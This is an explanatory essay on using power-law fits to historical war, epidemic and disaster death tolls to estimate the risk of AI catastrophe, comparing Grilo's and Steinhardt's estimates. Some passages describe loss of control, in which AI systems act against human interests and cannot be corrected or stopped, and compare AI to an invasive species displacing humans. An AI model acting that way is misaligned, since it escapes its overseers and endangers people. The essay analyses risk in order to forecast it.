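# Can the death tolls of past wars, epidemics and disasters be used to estimate the risk of AI catastrophe?

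## Casualty statistics and what it means to extrapolate them

Casualty statistics are counts of the people who died in past wars, epidemics and disasters. They follow a regular pattern of many small events and a few enormous ones, which researchers have described with fairly simple mathematics since the 1940s. Some forecasters now extend the same mathematics to events larger than any on record, including an AI catastrophe. The Second World War killed about 3% of the people then alive. What, if anything, does the record of wars imply about an event that kills 10% of humanity, or 100%?

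These percentages are death fractions, or the deaths from an event divided by the world population at the time. Ten per cent is a customary threshold for a global catastrophe, and *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) notes that the Global Challenges Foundation uses it. One hundred per cent is extinction, and the events that could cause it have either been very improbable historically or have no precedent. Since there are no past cases of human extinction to count, estimating its probability from the historical record requires extrapolating from less deadly events.

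### Heavy tails and power laws

Many measured quantities cluster around a typical value. The tallest man on record, for example, was less than five times the height of the shortest (Newman, *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*). The death tolls of wars vary far more. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) puts the median war between states since 1823 at 7,900 battle deaths and the Second World War at 16.6 million, about 2,100 times as many.

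A distribution is heavy-tailed when extreme events are common enough to account for much of the total, as is clearly the case for war deaths. Chatterjee and Chakrabarti (2016), in *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters*, add up 40.2 million deaths across two centuries of wars, about two fifths of them from the Second World War.

The English physicist and meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson found the pattern by sorting the conflicts of 1820 to 1945 by death toll. *Modeling the Self-Organized Criticality of War Size* (Cederman, 2001) gives his counts: 188 conflicts that killed about a thousand people, 63 that killed about ten thousand, 24 about a hundred thousand, 5 about a million, and the two world wars at about ten million each. Each tenfold increase in size cuts the number of conflicts to very roughly a third. A distribution is a power law when a tenfold increase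 in size divides the probability by the same factor wherever on the scale one starts.

In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) illustrates power laws by imagining that American heights followed one, with the average unchanged. Some 180 million Americans would stand 17 centimetres tall, nearly 60,000 would match the tallest man on record, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

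### Two exponents that differ by one

Researchers write a power law as p(x) ∝ x^(−α). Here p(x) is a density: it measures how thickly events crowd around the size x, and α, the density exponent, sets how quickly the crowd thins out as x grows. Anyone assessing a risk needs a different quantity, the chance that an event is *at least* a given size. That is the survival function:

S(x) = (x/xmin)^(−(α−1))

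The power law holds only above some minimum size, xmin. S(x) is the chance that an event above xmin reaches at least x, and α − 1 is the survival exponent.

In a power law whose density has exponent α, the cumulative distribution has exponent α − 1. The density is lower by a factor of 10^α for wars that kill between 1 and 2 million people than for wars that kill between 100,000 and 200,000. But the higher band is ten times as wide, so the expected number of wars in it is lower by a factor of only 10^(α−1). *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) gives both formulas, and Newman states that the cumulative exponent is 1 less than the original.

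Six papers and one book that fit power laws to battle deaths per war report density exponents between 1.35 and 1.74, with a mean of 1.60. The survival exponent is the density exponent minus 1, or about 0.6 at the mean. A war that has reached a given size therefore has about a 25% chance (10^(−0.6)) of becoming at least ten times larger. Of all wars that kill at least 10,000 people in battle, about 25% should kill at least 100,000 and about 6% at least a million. The 25% becomes 45% with a density exponent of 1.35 and 18% with one of 1.74.

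The formula is fairly accurate within the range of the data. Clauset fits a density exponent of 1.53 to the 51 interstate wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths. With that exponent, the survival formula predicts 0.8 wars as large as the Second World War among those 51, and there was one.

If a forecaster uses the density exponent instead of the survival exponent, the 25% shrinks to 2.5%. The error grows with the range of the extrapolation, so a hundredfold extrapolation gives an answer a hundred times too small. Extrapolating from larger death tolls to smaller ones, the same mistake makes the answer too large. For example, a forecaster might think that there is a 6% chance that AI kills everyone and that AI death tolls follow the same power law as wars. With a survival exponent of 0.6, that implies a 24% chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity. Using the density exponent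 of 1.6 instead gives 239%.

The original papers make it easy to confuse density and survival exponents. Clauset's 1.53 is a density exponent, and *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) gives a range of about 1.5 to 1.7 for whole wars using the same convention. Cederman instead fits a line to the cumulative frequencies and reports a slope of −0.41, which is a survival exponent and corresponds to a density exponent of 1.41. The top of the published range, 1.74, comes from González-Val's *War size distribution* (2015). That paper sets out the density and survival formulas correctly but then uses the same letter for the slope of a rank plot, which is a survival exponent. It gives a "Pareto exponent" of 1.74 in the text and describes others as "always less than 1" in a footnote, though the difference is mostly one of convention.

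### What the datasets count

The Correlates of War project, the usual source for these fits, lists wars since 1816 in which at least 1,000 combatants died within twelve months. González-Val counts 95 wars between states, 190 within states and 162 colonial or imperial wars in this list. Data from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) cover shorter and more recent periods but include conflicts with as few as 25 battle deaths. Peter Brecke tried to include civilian deaths in his Conflict Catalog, which goes back to 1400. EM-DAT, an international disaster database, records deaths since 1900 from causes including earthquakes, storms, droughts, epidemics, and industrial and transport accidents. For older epidemics, forecasters rely on historical lists in which many death tolls are rough reconstructions.

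Chatterjee and Chakrabarti fitted power laws to four of these sources. The last two columns below follow from their density exponents.

| Dataset | Period | Density exponent | Survival exponent | Chance of being at least ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlates of War | 1816–2007 | 1.63 | 0.63 | 23% |
| PRIO battle deaths | 1946–2008 | 1.54 | 0.54 | 29% |
| UCDP battle deaths | 1989–2014 | 1.64 | 0.64 | 23% |
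| EM-DAT, all disasters | 1900–2013 | 1.48 | 0.48 | 33% |
| EM-DAT, earthquakes | 1900–2013 | 1.51 | 0.51 | 31% |
| EM-DAT, miscellaneous accidents | 1900–2013 | 1.81 | 0.81 | 15% |

The rows are less alike than they look. Chatterjee and Chakrabarti count 1,957 "events" in the PRIO data, but Clauset, Walter and colleagues find only about 320 conflicts there, so most of those events must be single years of longer wars. A tenfold difference in deaths between two events may therefore be a difference between two years rather than between two whole wars.

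A bigger mistake is to confuse battle deaths with all deaths. Battle deaths leave out most of the civilians a war kills, along with later deaths from hunger and disease, but researchers prefer them because armies count their dead more reliably. *Can a war cause human extinction?*, a post by Vasco on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses a figure of 17.8 million combatant deaths for the Second World War, or 0.78% of humanity. Counting all deaths gives the 3% figure. Extinction would kill nearly 130 times as large a share of humanity as the worst war on record by the first count, and about 33 times by the second. An argument that takes its exponent from one kind of count and its starting point from the other mixes two different distributions.

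Dividing deaths by world population is also a choice, and Clauset objects that it amounts to assuming that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen more violent. When González-Val instead divided deaths by the population of the countries at war, the density exponent rose from 1.74 to 1.90, so the chance that a war above a given size is at least ten times that size fell from 18% to 13%.

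### What an extrapolation takes for granted

The Second World War killed about 3% of humanity. If we set these cautions aside and extrapolate from it with a survival exponent of 0.6, a war at least that deadly has a 49% chance of killing at least a tenth of humanity, which is 3.3 times as large a share, and a 12% chance of killing everyone. The same formula also gives a positive chance of killing more people than exist, so the curve has to bend or stop somewhere.

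Such a calculation assumes that big wars differ from small ones only in scale. *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations* explains that if one power law covers every size, then rare catastrophic wars do not differ statistically from common small ones, and the same political and social processes produce both. The calculation also assumes stationarity, meaning that the process producing wars does not change over time. On that assumption, Clauset estimates a 43% chance per century of another war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War. He finds the record since 1823 consistent with stationarity, including the long stretch without a world war since 1945, though his test could not rule out a modest change.

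The estimate also depends on which curve is fitted to the data. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman tested data on 115 wars and found both a power law and a lognormal plausible. A lognormal is a bell curve in the logarithm of size, and its tail eventually drops faster than any power law. The two curves are very hard to tell apart over the range of wars that have happened, but the three researchers warn that they can give enormously different answers far beyond it. The choice may not matter much for an event ten times larger than most of the sample, but for extinction it can matter more than anything else in the calculation.

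### From wars to AI

Applying these statistics to AI requires assuming that past disasters resemble an AI disaster. The set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar is the reference class, and the frequency of an outcome within it is the base rate. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, takes as one class every event that killed a significant share of humanity. He finds 11 since 1500 that killed at least 1% within a decade, a base rate of 2% per year. For events that kill 10%, the rate is 0.2%. The rate drops tenfold when the size rises tenfold, which means a survival exponent of 1, so frequency falls faster with size in his list than it does for wars alone. Steinhardt points out a flaw in the list, which shows the rate of catastrophes "increase" in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, even for famines, which better technology should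 have made rarer. Better record-keeping probably explains much of that.

*AI Reference Classes* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) considers other reference classes, including the extinction of intelligent species and known threats to humanity, from asteroids to bioterrorism. It uses a power law for the death tolls of bioterrorism. Data cannot settle which class to use, because the choice depends on a judgement about what AI is like.

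People usually use a base rate as a prior, the probability they assign before weighing the specific evidence about a case. Vasco calls historical war deaths "the most natural prior" for future war deaths. The smaller the prior, the stronger the evidence needed to reach a given probability. For example, evidence that is a thousand times more likely if AI will cause extinction than if it won't would raise a prior of one in a million to only about one in a thousand, but would raise a prior of one in a hundred to above 90%.

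The type of AI harm also matters. Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to hurt others, for instance to design a pathogen. Accidents are harms that nobody intended, such as the failure of an AI system that runs a chemical plant. AI used in war includes autonomous weapons and AI that helps commanders choose targets or decide when to escalate. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human interests and people can no longer correct or stop them. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of this in the very near term. Different types of harm can involve the same physical means. According to an article in Scientific American, nuclear war started by AI would probably leave survivors, while a pandemic is a plausible extinction threat. A terrorist, a malfunction,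 an army or the AI itself could set off either. Forecasters also disagree about which outcome they are forecasting. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that "p(doom)", the informal term for the probability of an AI catastrophe, means extinction to some people and the collapse of civilisation or loss of control over society to others. A loss of control that killed nobody could not be placed on any of these curves, because it would have no death toll.

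There are four positions on using these records. Some forecasters hold that extrapolating the historical record to extinction gives a probability so small that only extraordinarily strong evidence for AI extinction could overcome it. Others find the same history alarming, because catastrophes that kill 1% of humanity have occurred about twice a century and the record doesn't rule out a worse one next time. A third group thinks curves from wars and disasters are the wrong model, since an AI system beyond human control might kill nearly everybody or hardly anybody, and intermediate death tolls are unlikely. Some critics think no extrapolation can support a numerical estimate, whether high or low.

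## The view that history makes AI extinction very unlikely

Vasco Grilo has gone further than most in using casualty records to estimate the probability of extinction. He called past war deaths "the most natural prior" for future ones. His three studies, the latest being *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* (Grilo, 2024), cover terrorist attacks, wars since 1816 and conflicts since 1400. Each produced an annual probability that he describes as astronomically low. He concludes that it would take "extraordinary evidence" to believe that a war fought with AI, pathogens or nuclear weapons had a decent chance of killing everyone.

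This view is easy to defend for terrorism. The frequency of attacks falls faster with death toll than the frequency of wars does, with a density exponent of about 2.4 rather than 1.6. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed about 3,000 people, and by the survival formula an attack at least that deadly has roughly a one in a billion chance of killing all 8 billion. The view is harder to defend for wars, because the worst of them killed a few per cent of humanity and the extrapolation to extinction is therefore much shorter.

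### From war deaths to a probability

For the war study, Grilo took the number of combatants who died each year from 1816 to 2014, from fighting, disease or starvation, and divided it by the world population. Most researchers count deaths per war. Grilo counted them per year because a war that killed 8 billion people over a century would not necessarily end the species, since births could replace the dead. The world population grew by almost 5% even during World War II, between 1939 and 1945.

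He then kept only the worst tenth of the years, about 20, in which between 0.0153% and 0.150% of humanity died as combatants. He thinks a curve that also has to fit the quieter years, which make up most of the record, will usually be too flat at the top end.

To avoid cherry-picking, Grilo then tried all 111 types of distribution available at the time in SciPy, a widely used library of scientific software. His fitting program compares each curve with a histogram. He set the number of bars to the square root of the number of data points, which for 20 years comes to four or five. Many quite different curves can pass close to the tops of five bars, so it is unsurprising that 102 of the 111 explained at least 99.7% of the variation. These near-perfect fits therefore do little to show which curve is right further out.

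The data leave out civilians, so Grilo assumed that combatants make up half of all deaths, roughly the historical average. Extinction would therefore mean a year in which half of humanity dies as combatants, about 330 times the worst year in the data. For each curve, he calculated the chance that a year in the tail would be that bad, then multiplied it by 10% because only one year in ten falls in the tail he fitted.

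Finally, he took the median across the 100 best-fitting curves, which gives an annual extinction probability of 6.36 × 10^−14, or about once in 16 trillion years. The table shows the corresponding medians for smaller losses and for other assumptions about combatants.

| Combatants as a share of all deaths | War kills at least 1% of humanity in a year | At least 10% | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 45 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 1.1 billion |
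| 50% (Grilo's best guess) | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 29 million | 1 in 16 trillion |
| 90% | 1 in 15,000 | 1 in 625 million | 1 in 450 trillion |

The type of curve affects the estimate far more than the share of civilians does. A plain power law fitted to the same years gives 0.0122% a year, about two billion times the median. The study was prompted by researcher Stephen Clare's estimate of a roughly 1% chance of an extinction-level war this century, which is equivalent to 0.0124% a year. Clare used a power law for deaths per war. The close match is partly luck, since he had lowered his estimate in case war has become rarer, but without that adjustment the two figures would still differ by less than a factor of three. Counting by year rather than by war therefore hardly matters, and nearly the whole gap between Clare's figure and the median comes from including the other curves. Those curves give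 estimates from zero to about 3% a year. Their median is tiny, while the mean of the top hundred would have been 0.132%.

### Where the tail bends

Grilo's conclusion about future wars follows from these numbers only if past deaths are a sensible prior and the tail bends downwards well before it reaches 100%. His answer differs from Clare's because of the bend.

Grilo expects the curve to bend because a power law allows more deaths than there are people. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, supports using a generalised Pareto distribution instead. This family of tail curves includes the power law and also curves that stop at a maximum. The curve that best fits the war data has a maximum below extinction, so the probability of extinction under it is exactly zero. David Roodman had earlier found that switching from a power law to a generalised Pareto distribution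 made the estimated risk of a solar storm as big as the one in 1859 about a hundred times smaller.

The limit on deaths doesn't show where the curve begins to bend, though. The curve could stay straight until almost everyone is dead and then stop, with all the probability of the impossible death tolls assigned to extinction. The case for an early bend has to come from the data, and Aaron Clauset, who commented on a draft, thinks the data on the largest wars are too noisy to show the shape of the tail reliably.

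To get more data, Grilo used Peter Brecke's Conflict Catalog, which covers 601 years instead of 199. Old records miss many deaths, so he asked Brecke how many. Based on his answer, *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* assumes that the catalog contains 4% of the true deaths in 1400, 10% in 1700 and 90% in 1900. Brecke called his figures "not much better than a wild-assed guess". They matter because the correction moves the worst years from the two world wars to the first half of the 17th century, which includes the Thirty Years' War.

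The 111 curves did badly on these data. Their median estimate of extinction risk was zero and their mean was 0.592% a year. About one curve in twenty gave roughly 5% a year or more, which would have left humanity practically no chance of surviving from 1400 to 2000. The generalised Pareto's estimate rose from zero on the war data to 0.035% a year, while the power law's fell from 0.0122% to zero.

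Grilo put more weight on a simpler method. He fitted power laws to smaller and smaller sets of the worst years and estimated the extinction probability from each. With nearly half of the years included, the probability is close to Clare's figure. With a death-toll cut-off of 0.1% of humanity, it is about 0.001% a year. It falls steeply at higher cut-offs, reaching 8.98 × 10^−12 for the 32 worst years.

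He thinks 32 years are enough to rely on, but the worst years come from the period of the Thirty Years' War, which ran through 31 calendar years, from 1618 to 1648. If most of the 32 years belong to that one war, they are closer to a single observation than to 32. A run of years with similar death tolls at the top of the data would also produce such a plunge, whatever the true shape of the tail.

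### How extraordinary the evidence would have to be

Suppose Grilo's war figure is right anyway. It implies a risk of extinction from war of about 5 in a trillion over the 77 years to 2100. Raising that to 10% would take evidence 23 billion times more likely if a war is going to kill everyone than if it isn't. The power law gives about 0.9% over the same period, and raising that to 10% would take evidence only 12 times more likely. Someone who accepts the lower prior can therefore dismiss almost any argument about new weapons, while someone who accepts the higher one has to take even fairly ordinary arguments seriously.

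Clare proposed nuclear weapons as evidence strong enough to overcome the low prior. Grilo partly agreed, but when he estimated the risk of extinction by nuclear war from its effects rather than from past death tolls, he got 5.53 × 10^−10 a year. That is about 9,000 times lower than the figure he attributes to *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk by the philosopher Toby Ord. He suspects that many estimates are high because people who don't understand how an event would happen tend to pick a number between 1% and 99%, the range of everyday probabilities, even though the true probability may have a dozen zeros after the decimal point.

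Clare conceded that his own estimate was too high, but he thought something must have gone wrong with Grilo's. With a war in Ukraine, more than 12,000 nuclear warheads and armies interested in AI, he could not believe that the world would produce an extinction-level war only once in 15 trillion years. Grilo's best reply was that, among his curves, any that gives extinction at least a 0.0122% chance a year also implies that a war year that kills a tenth of humanity has at least a 14.8% chance of killing everyone. Grilo finds that far too high, while Clare finds it high, "though perhaps not ludicrously high". This disagreement is much easier to think about than one over an annual chance of one in 15 trillion, but past wars can't settle it, since none in the data came anywhere near killing a tenth of humanity in a year.

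The philosopher David Thorstad makes a similar demand for evidence, using different records. His *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (2023) disputes Ord's estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100, which are 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10,000 from natural ones. (Existential catastrophe includes the permanent collapse of civilisation as well as extinction.) The great plagues killed between a quarter and a half of the people in the regions they struck, and civilisation there faltered but recovered. The fossil record contains only one confirmed case of a mammal species dying out from disease, a rat on Christmas Island. Ord accepts much of this, so the dispute is over who needs to supply an argument. Thorstad thinks Ord does, because "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence".

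These rates are strong evidence against a high estimate for natural disease. They are weaker evidence against a high estimate for engineered pathogens, where Thorstad relies more on the doubts of biosecurity experts and on gaps in Ord's reasoning. He also remarks that nobody thinks 10,000 re-runs of COVID-19 would include an existential catastrophe, but this point is weak because, as a reader objected, the relevant sample is 10,000 different pandemics, some of them far more lethal. Thorstad and Grilo are also not fully independent sources, since Grilo refers his readers to Thorstad's series and cites him in calling Ord's figures very high.

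A newer argument reaches the same conclusion without starting from casualty records. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, by the blogger titotal (2026), attributes high estimates to the optimiser's curse. When people estimate many risks with large random errors and then rank them, the highest estimates tend to be too high. For example, suppose ten risks are all really one in a million, and the estimates typically miss by a factor of a hundred in either direction. The highest of the ten estimates will usually be about a thousand times too high. Correcting for this requires some idea of how large risks normally are, which a historical base rate could provide.

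Rarity in the past doesn't lead everyone to a small number. ÓhÉigeartaigh infers deep uncertainty from it instead.

### Epidemics are an exception

Grilo's method does not always give tiny probabilities. Grilo (2024), in *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?*, applied it to epidemics since 1500, again fitting power laws to fewer and fewer of the worst years. The extinction probability falls to 0.0206% a year, rises to 0.0823% as the cut-off gets stricter, and then moves between about one in a million and one in 100,000. It falls far below that range only when two years are left, which Grilo considers far too few to rely on. He concludes that a pandemic could possibly cause extinction, "at least on priors".

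The 0.0206% comes to about 1.6% by 2100. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting exercise for experts and people with strong forecasting records, the median specialist gave engineered pathogens a 1% chance of killing everyone by then. The method therefore gives a risk far below Clare's estimate for war but slightly above the biosecurity experts' estimate for engineered pathogens. This complicates the claim about AI and biological war, because a terrorist attack with a pathogen designed by AI could be grouped with past terrorist attacks based on its motive or with past epidemics based on its means, and the two priors are many orders of magnitude apart.

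The worst years in the epidemic data fall in the 1500s, when Old World diseases reached the Americas. A reader pointed out that today's population faces no comparable exposure. Grilo agreed, and put his own guess for natural pandemics below 10^−10 a year, at least two million times lower than the 0.0206% from his curve. That seems reasonable, but if knowing how an event works can lower an estimate by a factor of two million, people who fear AI can fairly ask why it shouldn't raise one by as much.

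### How far the argument reaches AI

Another reader asked whether the same approach would prove AI harmless if one extrapolated from the number of people machines have killed in car crashes and factory accidents. Grilo agreed that this would be a mistake, because deaths in car accidents reflect none of the factors that might lead AI to cause extinction. For AI he prefers the record of species extinctions, and he borrows Steinhardt's list of their causes. Species mostly die out when they meet another species that they have had no chance to adapt to and that doesn't depend on them, when a natural disaster strikes, or when either of these destroys their habitat. Advanced AI looks much more like a new species than a car does. Grilo thinks the greatest risk is that natural selection will favour AIs over humans.

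He therefore accepts that an astronomically low annual probability of AI extinction would make no sense. But he maintains that past wars and terrorist attacks are strong grounds for thinking that humanity won't die out in an AI *war* or an AI *terrorist attack*. He says, though, that his war estimate could easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude, and that it is a prior rather than his best guess about the actual risk.

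He separately estimates a 0.004% chance of extinction by AI malfunction before 2100. Spread evenly over the period, that is about 5 in 10 million a year, or about eight million times his war figure. It is much closer to the prior he cites for wild mammals, which is one in a million a year. He has also spoken well of the priors of Freitas-Groff, who encourages readers to adjust them by intuition.

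Some forecasters give lower estimates than Grilo. In *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, Grilo (2024) found that 7 of 163 participants in the forecasting tournament put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at exactly zero.

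## The view that history is itself a reason to worry about AI

Grilo's low figures depend on a curve that bends sharply somewhere beyond the worst events on record. Without the bend, similar records lead to much higher estimates. Jacob Steinhardt estimates a 5% chance over 25 years of an event that kills a tenth of humanity, counting only historical causes, and adds 10 percentage points for AI.

### How often catastrophes happen

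In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Steinhardt takes death tolls from Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour, and divides each by the world population at the time. He finds 85 events that killed at least 0.1% of humanity: 61 wars and famines, 15 epidemics, 6 instances of forced labour and 3 natural disasters. Of these, 17 killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, 11 of them since 1500. The European colonisation of the Americas took too long to be one of the 17, but they include two of the epidemics that came with it, both in Mexico.

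Steinhardt gets his base rate of 2% a year by counting those 11 events. He then extrapolates to 0.2% a year, or 5% over 25 years, for events that kill 10% of humanity, using his rule that frequency falls in proportion to severity. *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, a draft of the study, lists all 17 fast events. The worst since 1500 is the Second World War, which killed 3.1% of humanity. Only two events on the list killed more than a tenth: the Black Death, at 27%, and the Plague of Justinian in the sixth century, at 15%. The table compares the list with what his rule predicts.

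| Share of humanity killed | Predicted, out of 17 | Actual, out of 17 | Predicted, out of 11 since 1500 | Actual since 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 2% | 8.5 | 5 | 5.5 | 2 |
| At least 3% | 5.7 | 4 | 3.7 | 1 |
| At least 10% | 1.7 | 2 | 1.1 | 0 |

For the full list, the rule works well at the 10% level. Counting the two plagues directly over the roughly 2,250 years the list covers gives about 0.09% a year, or a bit over 2% in 25 years. That is less than half of Steinhardt's figure but still a lot.

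The events since 1500 fit much less well. A power law fitted to those 11 events has a survival exponent of about 2.7 instead of 1, which gives a 10% loss only about a one in 20,000 chance each year. Eleven events are too few for much confidence in that slope. Still, the heavy tail in Steinhardt's data comes mostly from two plagues that struck before anyone knew what caused infectious disease, so anyone who thinks medicine has changed the odds has good reason to choose an estimate below 5%.

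Six of the 11 events since 1500 were famines, and Steinhardt hopes that better food production and storage have made famines permanently rarer. If so, the base rate falls by roughly half. He is less confident about war, because he thinks the decline since 1950 is probably due to American dominance, which may be ending. No event on the list is more recent than the Second World War. But even if the chance of an event were still 2% a year, a gap that long would have about a one in five chance of occurring by luck, so the gap alone is weak evidence that the world has become safer.

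His rule also fails for smaller events. It predicts an event killing at least 0.1% of humanity about once every five years, but he finds one about every twelve. He suggests that historians may have missed many of the smaller events, which would not affect the estimate for large ones. He also suggests that the true curve may instead be lognormal, in which case 0.2% a year is probably too high.

### From rates to causes

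Steinhardt looks at what caused past catastrophes and asks which new things have the same properties. He does this in response to the common objection that the modern world differs too much from the past for old rates to be informative. Some catastrophes were natural events that were large from the start, such as droughts. Others came from organisms that copy themselves and that their victims have no defence against, such as new pathogens. The rest were caused by coordinated groups of people who wanted land, resources or power. To harm the whole world, something must either begin at that scale or reach it through self-replication or coordination.

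These causes often combined. According to the leading account of the Black Death, a changing climate drove rodents from the mountains of Asia into more populated regions, and famine in a cooling Europe weakened people before the disease reached them.

Steinhardt also looks at the extinction of other species. At the normal rate, about 4% of mammal species would have died out between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago. About 34% did, including most of those in the Americas and Australia. Following a scientific review, he attributes much of this to humans and some to the climate. Predators rarely exterminate their prey, because the prey evolves defences and a predator that runs out of prey starves. Humans avoided both limits because they reached animals that had never met them, and could live on plants and other game while the large animals died out. They also hunted in groups and made tools.

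Steinhardt thinks AI shares a worrying number of these properties. It can copy itself and adapt quickly by training on new data, and people have had no time to adapt to it. Developers could train AI systems to coordinate in groups of any size, whereas humans evolved to cooperate in groups of about 150. AI could also cause political unrest by putting people out of work. It could make mass surveillance easier and speed up the design of pathogens, though he admits that including these effects may be double-counting.

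The weakest point in the comparison with an invading species is that AI systems still need people to run power stations and make chips. Steinhardt himself says that one species usually wipes out another only if it can do without the other, so this dependence protects people, but only for as long as it lasts.

The extinctions also happened slowly. A loss of 34% of mammal species over 40,000 years is a yearly risk of about one in 100,000 for each species. That is roughly ten times the normal rate but still less than 0.03% over 25 years. The arrival of humans therefore supports raising the estimate for AI, but by far less than 10 percentage points unless AI acts hundreds of times faster than Stone Age hunters did. It is easy to believe that software could act that fast, but the fossil record is not evidence for it.

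Freitas-Groff tried to quantify the same comparison, using the share of large animals that died out soon after humans arrived and projections of how many mammal species people will eventually drive extinct. The weighted arithmetic mean is 6.69% and the weighted geometric mean is 0.524%, so the choice of mean changes the answer by a factor of about 13.

### The ten percentage points for AI

Steinhardt's main argument against his own worry is that none of the many technologies people have invented has yet caused a catastrophe that killed 1% of humanity. He considered including technological disasters in his data, but their death tolls were much smaller than those of wars or famines. He accepts in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* that this record should lower the prior for AI. AI might also reduce the danger from other causes, by helping with famines and climate change or by making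 people richer and politics calmer. He gives these points limited weight because they apply to many technologies, while "almost none are adapted self-replicators that can coordinate in groups".

He ends up adding 10 percentage points to the 5%, which is a big adjustment. Ten per cent over 25 years is about 0.4% a year, so he expects AI to be about twice as dangerous as wars, famines and epidemics put together. Of the steps that lead to this figure, only the list of death tolls is data, and its older entries are rough. The rule for severity is a curve fitted to 17 points. The resemblance between AI and past causes of mass death is a fairly good argument, but it gives no reason to add 10 percentage points rather than 1 or 30.

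Steinhardt presented the 10 points as a personal expectation and promised to justify them in his next post. In his plan for the series, *Forecasting AI (Overview)*, he titles that post *Forecasting Catastrophic Risks from AI* and describes it as his overall estimate for the period to 2050. He published the study of base rates in December 2023 and planned to release about one post a week, but the list of posts under his LessWrong username, jsteinhardt, runs to March 2025 and does not include the promised one. The closest is an earlier post in which he speculates about four ways AI could lead to catastrophe. But Steinhardt warns at the start of his study of base rates that stories are a bad way to predict the future, because most are too specific to be probable.

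### Wars larger than the Second World War

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller found the history of war alone so alarming that he considered ending a chapter of his book *Only the Dead* with just the words "We're all going to die." In that chapter, he fits a power law to battle deaths and finds that any given war has a 1 in 200 chance of becoming twice as bad as the Second World War and a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing 8 billion people. He saw no strong trend in how deadly wars have been over the past two centuries.

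His two probabilities are enough to recover the slope of his curve. The Second World War killed about 17.8 million combatants, so a war twice as bad would kill about 36 million, and 8 billion is about 225 times as many. Between those two sizes, the probability falls from 50 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000, or by a factor of 16.7. The survival exponent is therefore

ln(16.7) / ln(225) ≈ 0.52

This exponent is a little below the 0.6 typical of published studies, so Braumoeller's tail is slightly heavier than most. (Using the war's total death toll of about 65 million would give 0.68, but his curve describes battle deaths.) The exact exponent doesn't matter much here. With his 1 in 200 held fixed, varying the survival exponent from 0.35 to 0.74, the range in the literature, only changes the chance that a war kills 8 billion from about 7.5 in 10,000 to 0.9 in 10,000. The decision to use a power law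 at all matters far more, as Grilo's results showed.

Clare (2022), in *How likely is World War III?*, used Braumoeller's figures to estimate the risk of a war that kills 8 billion people by 2100. Wars have broken out about once every two years, so about 38 would start in the 77 years to 2100. If each has a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing that many people, the probability that at least one does is about 1.2%. Clare lowered this to about 1% because he thinks wars between great powers have probably become rarer. He began with 65% confidence that the risk of a great-power war had stayed constant at about 2% a year. At that rate, there was only a 21% chance of avoiding such a war for the 77 years since 1945, so he lowered his confidence to 35%.

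Even then, Clare had doubts about Braumoeller's model. It draws the size of each war at random, regardless of who is fighting, but a border dispute between India and China could grow far larger than one between Belize and Guatemala. He also found it hard to imagine how the Second World War could have kept escalating until it killed every Australian farmer.

When he conceded to Grilo that 1% was too high, he said he should have given more weight to the possibility that a power law is the wrong curve. He still kept the power law because it has at least some support from theories of war, and because he thinks globalisation and new weapons have made larger wars possible than the older data suggest.

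Even a little confidence in the power law keeps the estimated risk far above Grilo's figure. If someone gives the power law a 10% chance of being right and assumes that extinction is impossible under every other curve, their estimate of the risk this century is a tenth of the power law's 1.2%, or 0.12%.

Grilo rejects this kind of averaging. In his example, 33 curves give almost no risk and a 34th gives 0.0219% a year. The average is about 0.0006%, nearly all of it from the 34th curve, which he suspects deserves roughly no weight. But he fitted the other 33 to the same few data points, so they are not independent evidence and it matters little how many there are. It would be better to ask whether anything about how wars escalate favours one shape of curve over another, and Clare has at least the beginning of an argument about that.

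Braumoeller's curve is also a rough check on Steinhardt's estimate. It gives about a 0.05% chance per year of a war that kills 800 million people in battle, which is a quarter of Steinhardt's rate for events of any kind that kill 10% of people. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both estimates come from extending a straight line well beyond recent experience.

### Why a low average is a poor guide

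Epidemics are the clearest example of why a forecaster should not be reassured by the typical death toll. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) collected data on 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than a thousand people. The median death toll was 76,000 and the average was 4.9 million. The Black Death accounts for about two fifths of all the deaths, and without it the average drops to about 3 million.

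Cirillo and Taleb tracked the largest epidemic's share of total deaths as they added events. That share would shrink towards zero if the distribution had a finite average, but it did not. They then fitted a curve to the 25 or so epidemics that killed more than 200,000 people, after adjusting for the limit that world population places on deaths. Their tail parameter of 1.62 is the reciprocal of the survival exponent, so the survival exponent is about 0.62, almost the same as for wars. (The density exponent is also 1.62, by coincidence.) With the adjustment, they put the average epidemic at 7 million deaths rather than 4.9 million.

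The fit is imprecise. The tail parameter has a standard error of 0.52, which gives a 95% range of about 0.6 to 2.6. At the low end, a large epidemic has about a 2% chance of becoming ten times larger, and at the high end about 42%. Cirillo and Taleb concede in a footnote that more data might show the average to be finite, although they think it would still be too unstable to rely on.

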